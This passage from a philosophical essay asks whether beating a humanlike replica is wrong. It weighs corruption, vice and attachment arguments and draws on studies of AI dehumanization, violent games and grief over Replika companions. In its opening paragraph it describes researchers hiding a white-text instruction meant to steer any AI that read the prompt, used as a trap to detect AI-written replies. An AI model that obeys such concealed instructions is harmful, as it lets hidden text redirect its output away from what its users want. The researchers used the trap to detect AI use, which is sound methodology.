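The closest published experiment to the missing one is in *How Human is AI?* (Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges, 2026). The researchers recruited 200 Americans who supervised others at work, and had them use ChatGPT to write a public statement for a toy company and to think through an ethical dilemma. They told some participants to blame ChatGPT for its answers and say that it should feel ashamed, and others to express anger at it, praise it, or keep a neutral tone. Participants then had to reply without AI to an email from Jamie, a fictional subordinate who admitted forgetting an important test of a new product. To detect AI use, the researchers hid an instruction in white text to use the word "oblivious", and excluded 19 replies that contained it.

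Raters scored 151 emails from 1 to 5 without knowing what each writer had done earlier. Emails from people who had blamed ChatGPT averaged 2.08 for hostility and 2.78 for disappointment, compared with 1.21 and 1.61 for emails from people who had praised it. The researchers assigned people to the groups at random, so the differences are unlikely to come from hostile people choosing to be hostile to both ChatGPT and Jamie. This is a considerable advantage over surveys of people who abuse machines by choice.

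However, Bernays and colleagues report differences only between people who blamed ChatGPT and people who praised it. They report none between either group and the people who stayed neutral, so praising the machine may have made people gentler, while blaming it had no effect. They also don't report that people who had expressed anger at ChatGPT were any harsher towards Jamie, although anger sounds closer to abuse than blame does. Writing the email was very similar to the task before it. Participants had just spent several minutes criticising poor work and then had to respond to more of it, so they may have carried on in the same tone. No real person received the emails, and even the blamers' replies were not very hostile on average.

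Carry-over could be more likely for Carl than for these participants, because he chooses to beat the machine, does so repeatedly and enjoys it, while they followed an instruction once. It could also be less likely, because beating a machine in a basement is much less like answering a colleague's email than scolding a chatbot is.

### Seeing a mind in the machine

Some writers conclude from the corruption argument that people should treat humanlike machines with something like the respect they owe each other. Kim and McGill (2024), in *AI-induced dehumanization*, found that when people see more of a human mind in a machine, they may see slightly less of one in other people, which makes this advice risky.

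In the first study, 195 people watched the robot Atlas either dance or do parkour. Those who saw it dance thought it had more of a mind. They were then more willing to support bleak working conditions, such as replacing factory workers' meals with shakes or housing workers in tiny capsules. Their support averaged 3.04 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 2.64 for those who saw parkour.

Kim and McGill later measured the proposed process more directly. They had 280 people read an article about AI, which ended by saying either that AI could respond to emotions with remarkable empathy or that it could not really feel emotions as people do. Participants then rated AI and an ordinary person on a scale from 0 (an object with no intelligence) to 100 (a mature human being). Those who read about empathetic AI rated AI higher than the other group did (41 versus 27) and the person lower (78 versus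 83). Kim and McGill call this assimilation, meaning that people begin to think of the machine and the human being as similar, so their lower rating of the machine pulls down their rating of the human being.

Participants also made choices with small real consequences. After reading about the harsh treatment of workers in Amazon's warehouses, they could enter a draw for a gift card from Amazon or Costco. About 65% of those who had read about empathetic AI chose Amazon, compared with 52% of the others. In another study, people read about a virtual customer service assistant and could give a 25-cent bonus to a fund for the mental health of customer service staff. About 37% gave after reading that the assistant met customers' emotional needs, and 50% after reading that it summarised customers' details. The comparison is imperfect because the second group also read that the summary would help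 when a customer was passed to a human operator, which may have reminded them of the staff who would benefit.

Suppose Carl reads these results and starts treating his machine as a person because he wants to become a better man. He may come to see more of a mind in it, much as Tanibe and colleagues' participants did when they imagined repairing a robot. Assimilation could then lower his opinion of people a little. No experiment has tested this whole sequence, and Kim and McGill's participants only watched or read about machines, without treating them well or badly. It might also be possible to be gentle with a replica without seeing a mind in it, as people are with an old book. But anyone who recommends kindness to replicas for the sake of human beings has to consider that it could backfire.

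Kim and McGill's results support a different precaution, keeping in mind how machines differ from people. In one of their studies, some participants also read that Atlas could see infrared, ultraviolet and X-rays. Among these participants the effect reversed, and those who saw it dance attributed more humanity to people than those who saw it do parkour. LSE's *How friendly AI makes us treat real people worse* accordingly advises companies to emphasise how AI differs from people and to tell customers when they are dealing with a person. This is close to what Nozick thought would keep a clear-headed person safe. It gives Carl no reason to stop hitting a machine, provided he remembers that it is one.

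A replica of Anna would differ from the machines Kim and McGill studied. They deliberately left out androids with realistic skin and hair, so that they could study the effect of a perceived mind separately from that of a humanlike body. They add that very lifelike robots can make people feel that their own humanity is under threat, and that these people may respond by seeing more humanity in each other. Assimilation lowers people's view of human beings because they rate the machine lower, so it might also weaken if they rated a replica as highly as a person. However, Carl and Ben both know that their machines feel nothing, so they would always rate them lower in at least one respect.

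### Practice and relief

In *Ascribing consciousness to artificial intelligence*, Guingrich and Graziano suggest how carry-over might work. People have mental models, or schemas, of what a mind is like, and use them to work out how to interact with others. If a machine triggers the same schema as a person, habits that people form with the machine should appear with people too. Guingrich and Graziano therefore expect more carry-over from machines that people perceive as conscious.

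Carl doesn't believe that his machine is conscious, but Guingrich and Graziano think that a schema can operate without such a belief. They cite an experiment by Banks in which 469 people read about either a human or one of three robots. People's answers to indirect tests of whether they treated a robot as having a mind did not correlate with whether they said it had one. So Carl might sincerely deny that his machine has a mind and still respond to it as if it had one. The experiment did not test whether habits carry over from this kind of response.

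The account also cannot explain all the carry-over that researchers have found. Harrell and Traeger's bots gave people little reason to see a human mind in them, yet people cooperated less after playing with them. An experiment by Velez and colleagues, which Guingrich and Graziano describe, fits the account better. People who had played a video game with a helpful partner were then more generous to a stranger if they believed the partner was human, but not if they thought it was a computer. However, Harrell and Traeger found that helpful bots did make people more cooperative, so the evidence conflicts.

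Guingrich and Graziano contrast two possible effects of cruelty to machines. It could be "practice", which makes someone more likely to be cruel to people, or "relief", which makes him less likely to be because he has already vented the urge. They think the evidence favours practice, and rely partly on studies of children with voice assistants. Garg and Sengupta followed 18 families for an average of 58 weeks and found that children who gave loud commands to the assistant sometimes took the same aggressive tone with friends and relatives. One parent said of a son: "He thinks, as Google responds to such a tone, I would too."

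These are among the few long-term data on the subject. But they include no comparison with similar children who had no voice assistant, and young children shout at their parents anyway. The parent's explanation also differs from Flattery's. The boy had apparently learned that shouting works, which he could have learned without feeling or suppressing any pity for the assistant. Carl learns no such lesson about people from his machine, since he knows that a woman would call the police.

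Wood's objection to Kant requires relief, and one designer has proposed machines meant to provide it. Luria and colleagues suggest that people could release anger on "cathartic objects", such as a cushion that shakes harder the more sharp tools someone sticks into it. Luria has also proposed a humanlike bust that reacts with pain when people throw knives at it. The reaction is meant to give more relief than an ordinary pillow could.

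Guingrich and Graziano answer that research on venting gives little support to this idea. Releasing aggression does not generally reduce later aggression, and in some studies has increased it. People seem to benefit from expressing anger only when they also learn to handle it, as they may in therapy. In a 2021 study by Zhan and colleagues, people who wrote down their feelings or wrote to the person who had provoked them did not become less angry.

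Guingrich and Graziano go too far when they infer that bullying a chatbot "would only result in increased aggression toward other people." Venting could fail to relieve anger without making people more aggressive, and the studies they cite on venting did not use humanlike machines. Still, their review makes it less likely that beating replicas would protect people. The research is only partly relevant to Carl, who beats the machine because he enjoys it, not to work off a grievance. Evidence about angry people doesn't show what a habit of enjoying apparent pain does to someone who was calm to begin with.

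### Violent games and cruelty to animals

Violent video games seem a better comparison for Carl than venting, because players hurt humanlike figures for fun while knowing that nothing suffers. Lima and Morisseau write that researchers have now largely reassessed the claim that games harm players' personalities and make them more violent. They draw a parallel with AI assistants, and find little evidence that users who abuse an assistant go on to treat people the same way. If years of shooting lifelike characters leave most players no more violent, this supports Sweeney's suggestion that our beliefs about a victim limit what we learn from hurting it.

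The comparison with games has limits. A game usually gives its player a goal other than causing pain, such as winning a battle, and many of the victims shoot back. Carl's only goal is to hear the machine beg. He also uses his fists, so he practises the movements of an assault, while a player only presses buttons.

Games may also affect what players think of a group of people without making them violent. Lima and Morisseau cite evidence that sexist content in games influences players' attitudes and reinforces gender biases. They also describe a study by Ford and colleagues in which sexist humour made men, mainly those already hostile to women, more likely to defend women's existing position in society. Carl's replica looks like a woman, so he may be rehearsing an attitude to women as well as a way of hitting. However, Lima and Morisseau doubt that the setting reinforces social norms when a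 person is alone with a machine, as Carl always is.

Cruelty to animals is the oldest comparison and the one Kant used. People who are cruel to animals are more often violent to people too, but this has several possible explanations. Hurting animals may harden people, as Kant thought. Some people may be callous from the start and hurt animals and people alike. Or a violent home may teach a child to hurt both. Even if the cruelty to animals came first, that would not show that it caused the violence to people, since a callous child may start with animals simply because they are smaller and cannot tell anyone. Hogarth's engravings of Tom Nero fit all three explanations.

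The same problem affects any survey of people who abuse machines. Suppose that 100 people in a group of 1,000 are callous. Half of the callous people abuse machines and half mistreat people, but neither habit influences the other. Among the remaining 900, one in ten abuses machines and one in ten mistreats people, again independently. In total, 140 people abuse machines, and 34 of them (24%) also mistreat people. Of the 860 who don't abuse machines, 106 (12%) mistreat people. Those who abuse machines are about twice as likely to mistreat people, even though in this example abusing machines had no effect on how anyone treated people.

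Something like this may explain a finding by Strait and colleagues, reported by Lima and Morisseau, that people who wrote abusively about robots on Twitter were also more often abusive in their other tweets. Strait and colleagues attributed this to some people being more antisocial than others. De Angeli and Brahnam found that people insulted a chatbot far more often, and more aggressively, than people insult each other in conversation, and concluded that users knew their words were harmless. This suggests that many people restrain themselves with human beings but not with machines, as Nozick would expect of people who keep the difference in mind.

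Even solid evidence that hurting animals hardens people would not transfer directly to replicas. Someone who torments a dog does much the same thing physically as Carl, but he usually gets used to causing pain that he believes is real, and Carl does not believe the replica feels pain. People who play games share Carl's belief, but their physical actions are different.

### People who watch the abuse

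Cruelty to machines might also affect people who see it. Times Higher Education's *Revealing Psychological Pathways Shaping Behavior of Customer Witnessing Robot Mistreatment* (2026), an article sponsored by Hanyang University ERICA in South Korea, describes experiments by Taeshik Gong, a marketing professor there. Participants watched videos of customers mistreating service robots. According to Gong, witnesses may come to regard rudeness as normal and copy it, or they may feel empathy for the robot and behave more considerately. Which response prevails depends on how humanlike the robot is and on the witness's moral identity, which is roughly how much being moral matters to the witness's sense of self. Humanlike features such as expressive eyes can increase empathy.

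If a closer likeness makes witnesses more sympathetic, publicly beating a replica might spread less cruelty than publicly beating a cleaning robot. Gong suggests that rudeness to robots "may" spread to how customers treat human staff, but this is a conjecture from his results. Lima and Morisseau give a reason to take it seriously when the machine seems female. Bystanders will probably take sexist insults to the machine as a comment on real women, and may come to see such talk as normal. Carl has no audience, so this concern could count against him only if he filmed his evenings and shared them.

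## Cruelty to a replica as a vice in itself

If a perfect study found that beating machines has no effect on how people treat each other, the corruption argument would give Carl no reason to stop. Many people would still think badly of him, and the vice argument is meant to explain why they would be right.

### The steps of the argument

Virtue ethics is a tradition in moral philosophy that begins by asking what sort of person one should be. In the West, it is largely inspired by Aristotle. A virtue is a good character trait, such as kindness, and a vice is a bad one. These traits involve feelings as well as conduct. A kind person helps people, wants to help even when he can't, and is glad to hear that someone else has helped them. To judge an action, a virtue ethicist asks what kind of person would do it and why.

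Applied to Carl, the vice argument runs as follows:

1. Carl takes pleasure in what he treats as someone's suffering.
2. Taking pleasure in what one treats as suffering is cruel.
3. Cruelty is a vice whether or not anyone suffers.
4. An act that expresses a vice is open to criticism, even if it changes nothing.
5. So Carl's beatings are open to criticism.

The third premise is easy to support. Suppose a woman is delighted to hear that her rival's child has died, but the news turns out to be false. Her delight was cruel even though it hurt nobody and the death never happened.

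The fourth premise is about expressing a vice, which is more than revealing it. If Carl truthfully wrote in his diary that he enjoys other people's pain, the entry would reveal his cruelty, but writing it would not be cruel. If he beats the machine because he enjoys what looks like pain, the beating itself comes from his cruelty.

The problem is that "treats" is ambiguous. The woman believed a child had died, whereas Carl does not believe anything is suffering. If treating something as suffering requires believing that it is, the first premise is false. If it only requires responding to an imitation of suffering, the second premise looks doubtful, because people who enjoy a bloody play also respond to an imitation.

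### Sparrow's robot dog and robot butlers

In February 2015 Boston Dynamics released a video of its four-legged robot Spot. A man kicks it hard in the side, and it lurches and recovers its footing. Sparrow (2020), in *Virtue and vice in our relationships with robots*, notes that many commenters felt sorry for the robot or called the kick cruel. Because not everyone reacts this way, he adds imaginary cases. In one, the robot looks much more like a real dog, and it flinches, cowers and cries out. Its owner, who bought it for this purpose, beats it in a growing rage and finally "kills" it with a baseball bat. Sparrow finds it hard not to think the man is doing something reprehensible.

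In another case, a man owns a black robot butler and a white one. He speaks politely to the white butler and treats it gently. He orders the black one around, often swears at it and sometimes beats it viciously. Sparrow suspects that many people will find this both racist and wrong.

Sparrow prefers to explain these judgements without the corruption argument. People have argued for decades about whether violent films, pornography and games influence behaviour, and he thinks both sides are so entrenched that an argument relying on such influence will persuade only those who already believe in it. He turns to virtue ethics because he thinks a vice consists partly of characteristic thoughts, emotions and fantasies. Someone can therefore show cruelty to a robot whatever he does later, since "only a cruel person would take pleasure" in torturing one.

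The butlers are a better example than the dog. The man with the baseball bat may just have a foul temper, and people with foul tempers hit printers too. But if the two butlers are the same model with the same software, nothing about the machines explains why their owner thanks one and beats the other. The most likely explanation is his attitude toward black people, which concerns real people even if he takes it out only on a machine. Carl owns only one replica, so we can't make a similar comparison to find out what explains his behaviour.

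### Why kindness to a machine may not be a virtue

Sparrow thinks that people can show real vice in how they treat robots but not real virtue. He sees nothing admirable, for example, in someone who pats her robot dog every day, takes it for walks and gives it treats. He has not tested how many people share both intuitions, although audiences at his talks mostly seemed to.

Sparrow defends the asymmetry partly by arguing that we should be more suspicious of apparent virtue than of apparent vice. As Aristotle observed, there are more ways to go wrong than to go right, and overlooking someone's vice does more damage than overlooking their virtue. He thinks this is why we consider attempted murder nearly as bad as murder, even when the attempt was hopelessly incompetent, while a hopelessly incompetent attempt to help makes us doubt that the person cared about helping. Attempts to hurt a robot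 or do it good must both fail, but on this view the failure counts heavily only against seeing the kindness as a sign of virtue.

Sparrow concedes that this only makes kindness to a robot less of a virtue and doesn't show that it is no virtue at all. For the stronger conclusion, he relies on practical wisdom, Aristotle's term for understanding what a good human life is and how to live it in a particular situation. Aristotle held that every virtue requires practical wisdom, which in turn requires some knowledge of how the world works. A person with practical wisdom would know that patting a robot benefits no one. Vice doesn't require practical wisdom, so a cruel person can be just as cruel when his cruelty is misdirected.

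Coeckelbergh (2021), in *Does kindness towards robots lead to virtue?*, objects that vice requires knowledge too. A person who deliberately does wrong must know something about the world and about whoever he means to harm. If he has no idea that he is doing wrong, it is doubtful that he is vicious. Coeckelbergh also suggests that people could train themselves in kindness with robots, as pilots train in simulators. Sparrow can accept this. He does not deny that someone could become kind by practising on a robot, only that the practice is already kindness, just as training in a simulator is not yet flying. The point about knowledge is a more serious problem for him, because Carl knows that his victim does not exist.

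On Sparrow's view, Ben's tenderness towards his machine is at best morally neutral. But Sparrow allows that a feeling about a robot can concern what the robot represents. If someone winces at a kick to a robot dog because she cares about dogs, her wince is evidence of a kind disposition. Yet he does not see how patting a robot dog could express affection for real dogs. Ben's case seems different, because his machine represents one particular person whom he loved. People lay flowers on graves without believing that the dead are aware of them, and we do not think these people lack practical wisdom. Ben may be doing something similar if he straightens the machine's collar because Anna could never stand a crooked one.

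### A duplicate that nobody can tell from a person

Sparrow makes an exception for reasonable mistakes. If someone takes a robot for a person or an animal, and could not be expected to know better, her kindness to it might be real. He thought this was rare, because in 2020 engineers were far from building robots that could reasonably fool anyone for more than a moment.

A perfect duplicate would make such mistakes common. Suppose Carl's machine gets out one night and a passer-by finds it crying on a bench. She takes it for an injured woman, wraps her coat around it and waits with it for an ambulance. Her kindness benefits nobody, but she would have done the same for a real woman and for the same reasons. Sparrow says only that her response "might" be virtuous, because one could hold that practical wisdom depends on the actual facts and not on what a person could know. That view seems harsh,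 since she met a machine by pure luck.

Sparrow's exception depends on what a person believes about the duplicate, however perfect it is, so it does not cover Ben, who knows he lives with one. Cruelty also depends on belief. If a stranger attacked Carl's machine in an alley because he thought it was a woman, he would be as cruel as if he had attacked a real woman. Carl can claim to be pretending because he knows that his victim is a machine, but the stranger could not.

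In a world with perfect duplicates, however, Carl would have to be careful about which figure he hits. If he came home to a dark house and struck the woman in the kitchen without checking whether she was his machine or a visiting neighbour, he would show reckless disregard for people, even if he had hit the machine.

### Astrid and her cat

Carl's secrecy has a parallel in a case that Carruthers uses in *The Animals Issue* to discuss cruelty to animals. Astrid leaves the solar system for good in a rocket, with a cat for company and no radio. Out of boredom, she starts using the cat as a dartboard. Carruthers denies that animals have moral standing, but he agrees that what Astrid does is very wrong. Since no animal lover will ever find out and be upset, he concludes that it is wrong because it shows her to be cruel.

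The case becomes much less persuasive if Astrid throws her darts at a screaming replica instead. Carruthers accepts that cats feel pain, and most readers probably object to the darts on the cat's behalf, whatever his theory implies. Those readers may have no objection when nothing is in pain. Others will still find something repellent about a woman who passes the time by making a human figure scream. But their judgement about the cat gives that reaction no independent support, because the cat's pain could fully explain the judgement.

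Carruthers also describes a version without a victim, in which Astrid has brought a companion who once told her she could do what she liked with his corpse. When he dies, she cuts him into small pieces, stores them in the refrigerator and feeds them to the cat. He feels nothing and has waived any rights in the matter, but Carruthers still thinks she acts very wrongly, because she displays a disrespectful and inhuman attitude towards him and towards humanity in general.

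A replica is more like this corpse than like the cat, since neither the replica nor the corpse can feel anything. But the corpse is what remains of a man Astrid knew, and Carruthers supports his verdict by noting that every culture has practices for honouring the dead. Customs for honouring machines are far from universal, though Japanese temples have held funerals for robot dogs. A replica of Anna falls somewhere between a corpse and an ordinary machine, because it has her face but was never her. The corpse case therefore gives some support to the claim that an act can be wrong because of the attitude behind it, even if nobody is harmed, but less support to the claim that beating a replica must express such an attitude.

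Carruthers's explanation also brings him closer to the corruption argument than Sparrow is. He thinks a cruel character is bad because it is likely to lead to cruelty towards people. That gives us a reason to condemn an act that displays the trait, even if the act never leads to anything, as in Astrid's case. But this reasoning works only if people who enjoy tormenting animals tend to be cruel to people too. Carruthers thinks this depends on culture. In the West, parents use pets to teach their children kindness, so attitudes to animals and to people are closely linked. In a culture without pets, someone who slowly strangles a dog because this supposedly improves the meat would not be displaying cruelty.

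On that account, whether Carl displays cruelty depends on how attitudes to replicas and to people are linked in his society, and it is too early to know. If children grew up smashing humanlike machines as casually as they now burst balloons, a man who enjoyed smashing them might not be displaying cruelty. Sparrow avoids this consequence because he doesn't make whether an act is vicious depend on such a link.

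Coeckelbergh doubts that we could call a completely isolated person virtuous, because a virtue that can never have consequences seems to mean very little. If the same is true of vice, Astrid would stop being cruel once she could no longer affect anyone. But a disposition includes what someone would do if she had the chance. A wine glass is still fragile when locked in a vault, and Astrid could be cruel in the same sense if she would enjoy hurting anyone who came aboard.

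### Habits, practices and the virtuous owner

Coeckelbergh (2018), in *Why Care About Robots?*, calls the appeal to virtue probably the strongest ethical argument against mistreating robots. He argues that habitually mistreating robots worsens a person's character, even if that person never mistreats a human being. This is a causal claim that needs evidence, as does Kant's claim that cruelty dulls sympathy. Sparrow's version doesn't depend on such an effect, because it claims only that the cruelty is already present when Carl raises his fist.

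Cappuccio, Peeters and McDonald (2019) combine the two ideas in *Sympathy for Dolores*, arguing that abusing a robot first of all reveals a defect of character, and secondly strengthens it, both in the abuser and in people who copy him. They draw on the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who describes virtues as predispositions to behave in morally appropriate ways and warns that technology can lead to "moral deskilling", a loss of the skills that good conduct requires. They argue that social robots encourage this loss because the robots seem to recognise their owner as a person and a superior but require no consideration in return. On their account, even someone unfit to have power over others can therefore become a master.

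The vice that worries them most is therefore entitlement, which does not require pleasure in apparent pain. Ben could develop it too, since his machine never asks anything of him. The New Atlantis' *We Must Steward, Not Subjugate Nor Worship AI* describes a girl who smashes her doll simply because it is hers and she can. The essay calls this a base impulse that civilisation teaches us to restrain, and says restraint is especially important with lifelike robots. The girl need not imagine that the doll is in pain, so the argument about cruelty does not cover whatever is wrong with her conduct. If Carl mainly enjoys having absolute power over something, domination may be a better name for his vice than cruelty.

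People also learn from each other how to treat machines. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre argued that we acquire virtues through practices, shared activities with their own standards of excellence. We presumably learn vices from other people too. A boy who kicks a robot may have learned to kick at home or at his football club, and it would be short-sighted to criticise only him. Carl beats his machine alone, but a company built it to beg, and he may have learned from other men to find a woman's begging entertaining. Others therefore share some of the blame, though Carl is still responsible for what he does.

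Navon (2021), in *The Virtuous Servant Owner*, takes a model of good conduct from Maimonides, the medieval Jewish philosopher. Maimonides wrote that the law allowed an owner to work a slave relentlessly, but that virtue and wisdom required the owner to be merciful, share every dish with the slave, speak to him calmly and listen to his complaints. Navon says nothing can justify human slavery today, but he thinks these rules, apart from the one about food, suit the owners of what he calls mindless humanoids. In his view, owners should say "please" and "thank you", and never raise their voice or their hand in anger. He argues that thinking of the machine as a slave also reminds its owner that it isn't a person, because otherwise the owner would have to think of himself as a slaveholder.

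Sparrow could agree that Carl should not raise his hand but deny that an owner deserves moral credit for following the rules. The rule about courtesy is harder to defend as a way of avoiding vice. Someone can tell a machine "lights off" in a flat voice without despising anyone. If such curtness is bad, it is probably for the reason the corruption argument gives, that it could spread to conversations with people, as Gu and colleagues suspect.

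### The objection that it is only pretence

Carl can reply that, unlike the incompetent murderer in Sparrow's comparison, he is not trying to hurt anyone and does not believe he is doing so. A man who stabs a wax dummy has tried to kill someone if he mistook it for a sleeping person, but not if he knew it was wax. Carl knows that his machine feels nothing, so his beatings are not failed attempts to cause pain, and the comparison does not show that he is cruel.

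According to Navon, the philosopher Raffaele Rodogno compares robot pets to fiction, much as Sweeney does with social robots. An owner can enjoy his robot's welcome without believing that the robot is happy to see him. If the same is true of Carl, he may enjoy the beatings as other people enjoy playing the villain. Navon rejects the comparison because our relationships with fictional characters are temporary, passive and in our own minds, whereas a robot shares our physical space and we interact with it for years. These differences make Carl's evenings more vivid than reading a novel, but an actor in a long-running play is still pretending, even though he also moves around a real room and strikes real bodies.

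Cappuccio and colleagues reply that people's emotional responses to robots are "neither pretended nor simulated", and that it makes no moral difference whether the agent knows he is dealing with a robot. They are right that Carl's pleasure is real, but that does not settle whether it is cruel, which depends on what he is pleased about. A theatre audience's tears are real too, yet people can cry at a death on stage without believing it is real or wanting it to happen.

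But pretence does not excuse everything. If a man spent his evenings happily picturing a colleague under torture, we would think badly of him even if he knew she was safe at home, because the daydream seems to express what he wishes on her. By contrast, someone who enjoys murder mysteries doesn't usually wish that more people were murdered. Sparrow concludes that enjoying representations of unethical behaviour is itself unethical, which would condemn a large part of the public for watching crime dramas. The vice argument needs a narrower claim that condemns the daydreamer but not people who enjoy crime fiction.

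### Five people who strike a replica

An actor plays a torturer and strikes a replica on stage every night while it screams. He enjoys the scene because he performs it well and the audience gasps. He would enjoy a scene of weeping over a body just as much, so he isn't being cruel. We might reconsider if he began to look forward to the screams themselves and kept striking the replica in his dressing room after the show.

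Cappuccio and colleagues discuss an engineer who kicks replicas to check that they keep their balance. They exempt him because he has never formed a social relationship with the robots and his task requires him not to. This reason is too broad, because it would also exempt a sadist who bought a new robot to torment every evening and never formed a relationship with any of them. A better reason is that the engineer kicks the robots to find out whether they fall over. The man who kicked Spot presumably had the same purpose, so Sparrow's account of cruelty gives no reason to condemn that kick, even though the video of it is his opening example.

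A trainee surgeon practises on a replica that bleeds, flinches and pleads, so that she will keep her head when she treats a conscious patient in an emergency. By the end of the year, its pleading no longer affects her. Although she may seem callous, she knows that nobody is in danger, so her calm would be a vice only if she were just as unmoved by a patient's fear. Her case differs from that of a doctor whom Carruthers describes. When a man collapses in a hotel bar full of medical staff, the doctor believes that he is in danger but goes on sipping her martini without the least impulse to help. Others reach him quickly, so her inaction does him no harm, but it shows that she is indifferent to suffering.

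A video game player shoots hundreds of humanlike characters. If he wants to win and would enjoy the game just as much with the screams switched off, the apparent suffering is incidental to his pleasure. Some players ignore the game's goals and look for ways to torment a harmless shopkeeper. Often they are curious about what the program will do, or they find the result funny because it is so absurd and would stop laughing if they thought someone was really hurt. But a player could also do it because he likes to imagine a person at his mercy, and then he is harder to distinguish from Carl.

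Carl is not performing, testing anything or learning a skill. He enjoys beating the machine because it looks and sounds like a woman in pain. If he would enjoy beating a punchbag just as much, the charge of cruelty would fail, but he would not. Even so, enjoying a likeness of pain is not enough to make him cruel. In some couples' role play, one partner begs for mercy and the other enjoys the begging only because he knows it is not sincere. He would stop at once if he thought it was. If Carl is like that, and would feel sick if he learned that the machine had felt every blow, his pleasure depends on the pretence and the vice argument does not show that he is cruel.

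Cruelty to a replica is therefore a vice in itself only if the agent enjoys the apparent suffering because it resembles real suffering, and this enjoyment expresses an attitude towards real people. He may, for example, want some of them to suffer, think that women exist for his use, or, like the owner of the butlers, despise black people. He need not act on this attitude, since a man who would hurt women if he didn't fear prison is cruel even if he never hurts one. The vice argument is therefore distinct from the corruption argument.

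Carl's behaviour suggests this about him but does not prove it. He may not know it himself, because few people can say reliably how they would feel about something they have never faced. The charge would be more convincing if he paid extra for more realistic screams, named the machine after a woman who had turned him down, or found his evening spoiled when the machine calmly told him that it could feel nothing and that he should carry on.

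Motive can change how we should judge cruelty to a robot, even when the acts are the same. Cappuccio and colleagues compare a man who rapes and tortures robots to satisfy an obsession with one who does the same things in a supervised therapy programme to overcome his violent tendencies. They condemn the first man and think we should judge the second differently. The patient may have the same cruel desires, but he regards them as a fault and is trying to get rid of them, whereas the first man looks forward to indulging them.

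## Harm to people attached to a replica

If beating the machine makes Carl dangerous or expresses contempt for people, everyone has some reason to object to it, and Ben has no more reason than a stranger. But Ben lives with a machine like Carl's, and he loved the woman whose face both machines have. The attachment argument concerns people like him. It is simplest to state for Ben's own machine:

1. Ben cares deeply about his replica of Anna.
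2. Cruelty to it would hurt Ben or disrespect something he cares about.
3. People owe it to each other not to do either without a good reason.
4. Enjoying the cruelty is not a good enough reason.
5. So people owe it to Ben not to treat his replica cruelly.

The argument does not depend on anyone's motives. A removal man who carelessly drops the machine down the stairs, or a manufacturer that erases its memory to save storage, could hurt Ben as much as a sadist could. So if the argument works, it supports duties well beyond avoiding cruelty.

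But Carl beats a different machine, which he owns. The argument applies to him only with the further premise that cruelty to any machine with Anna's face hurts Ben or disrespects something Ben cares about.

### What Ben could complain of

Suppose Carl breaks into Ben's house, smashes his humanlike replica and then pays for a new one of the same model. If Carl had smashed a washing machine, the payment would settle most of what he owed. With the replica, Ben could still complain of grief, the loss of something with sentimental value, offence or disrespect.

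Ben may grieve as if Anna had died a second time, and a new machine does not make up for that. But grief alone doesn't show that anyone did wrong. A woman who leaves her husband may cause him more grief than Carl causes Ben, and she is still free to leave. Carl was not free to touch Ben's machine, so Ben's grief makes an existing wrong much worse. Grief can also create a duty that property law does not. If Ben only rented the machine, the firm would own it but would still owe him a warning before wiping its memory.

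An object has sentimental value when someone values it for its connection with a person or a past. Ben's machine sat opposite him at breakfast for two years, a history its replacement lacks. If Carl had secretly swapped the two and copied over the memories, Ben would feel no loss but would still have lost the machine he valued. The price of a replacement doesn't cover this loss. Even an owner can have a duty based on sentimental value. Someone who inherits a house full of old letters ought to ask the rest of the family before burning them, although she now owns them.

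Offence, the shock or disgust people feel when they see or hear about something, is a much weaker basis for a duty. Some people are revolted by tattoos or mixed marriages, and nobody owes it to them to avoid either. Ben's revulsion at hearing about Carl's basement likewise doesn't oblige Carl to stop. At most, offence supports a duty not to do certain things where others cannot avoid seeing them.

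Someone can be disrespected without losing anything or feeling bad. Suppose Ben's lodgers throw a party while he is away, pass his machine around and mock him for loving it. They put it back unharmed, and he never hears about it. They have still treated his love as though it did not matter. A thief who takes Ben's car causes him a loss but may have nothing against him. People can also have a duty to avoid this kind of disrespect, but only if they know, or could easily guess, that someone loves the thing.

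When Carl beats his own machine, Ben doesn't lose an object of sentimental value. Any complaint Ben has must come from disrespect, or from his distress if he finds out.

### How attached people become

The first premise is easiest to support with evidence about chatbots. Users of the app Replika design a companion to talk to, and many treat the companion as a partner. In early 2023, after facing a ban from Italy's data protection authority, the company removed erotic role play. Kitco's *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* (2023) describes a user named Butterworth, who had been in a relationship with his chatbot, Lily Rose, for three years and had declared himself married to her in the app. One day in February, the chatbot began to rebuff him. According to Annenberg School for Communication's *What is Real About Human-AI Relationships?*, Replika users resented and mourned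 what felt to them like a change of personality. On Reddit, people described their companions as "lobotomized".

The Debrief's *She was and is pregnant with my babies* reports a study of 29 people, aged 16 to 72, who used Replika's romantic partner mode and described their relationships in writing. Many treated the chatbot as a spouse. Some role-played weddings and pregnancies, and some described emotional breakdowns after the update. The group was small and included only people who had chosen a romantic partner, so the study can't show how common such strong attachments are.

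In experiments, users of AI companions reported feeling closer to the companion than to their best human friend. They also mourned its loss more than the loss of various inanimate products. The second comparison matters for the attachment argument because property rules might protect people well enough if they felt the same about losing a companion as about losing a phone.

People can also become attached to a general-purpose chatbot. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users protested that the company restored the older model for paying customers within days. People can even become attached to machines that don't resemble a person. Soldiers have become unexpectedly close to mine-clearing robots, and some households have grown attached to a robot vacuum cleaner.

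People often mourn replicas that have no physical form, such as AI companions. *What Happens When an AI Companion "Dies"?*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, summarises MIT Media Lab research on posts from five online communities, including ones devoted to Replika and Character.AI. The researchers found that users' distress depended less on the technical change than on how they interpreted it. Many users distinguished the companion from the company and the model that ran it, so they could believe the companion still existed but the platform had trapped or censored it. When the loss seemed reversible, some got stuck trying to restore the old personality from archived chats.

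If Ben thinks about his machine in this way, he might accept a new body with the old memories as the same companion. Beating the body would then hurt him less than an update that changed how the machine talked. Replika's users suffered although nobody had been cruel to their chatbots. Their grief suggests that the company owed them some warning, but it does not by itself show that the company should have kept the feature, since a company can have good reasons to remove one.

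None of this evidence quite fits Ben and Carl. Most of these companions were not copies of anyone, whereas Ben loved Anna long before he had a machine. This might deepen his attachment, or it might make him notice what the machine gets wrong. More importantly, Replika's users lost their own companions rather than learning that a stranger was abusing another copy. The evidence therefore gives good reason to think that smashing Ben's machine would hurt him badly, but little reason to think that Carl's abuse of another copy would.

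### When one person's attachment binds another

Coeckelbergh proposes that we should spare a robot if someone has a relationship with it and has developed feelings for it. He calls this protection "indirect moral standing" and thinks several other conditions could also justify it. In one of his examples, someone decides not to hit a care robot out of respect for the feelings of a patient it comforts, and the patient may ask others to show the same respect. The relationship can be one-sided, so the robot need not really care about the patient. Ben's relationship with his machine therefore qualifies, even though the machine does not love him back.

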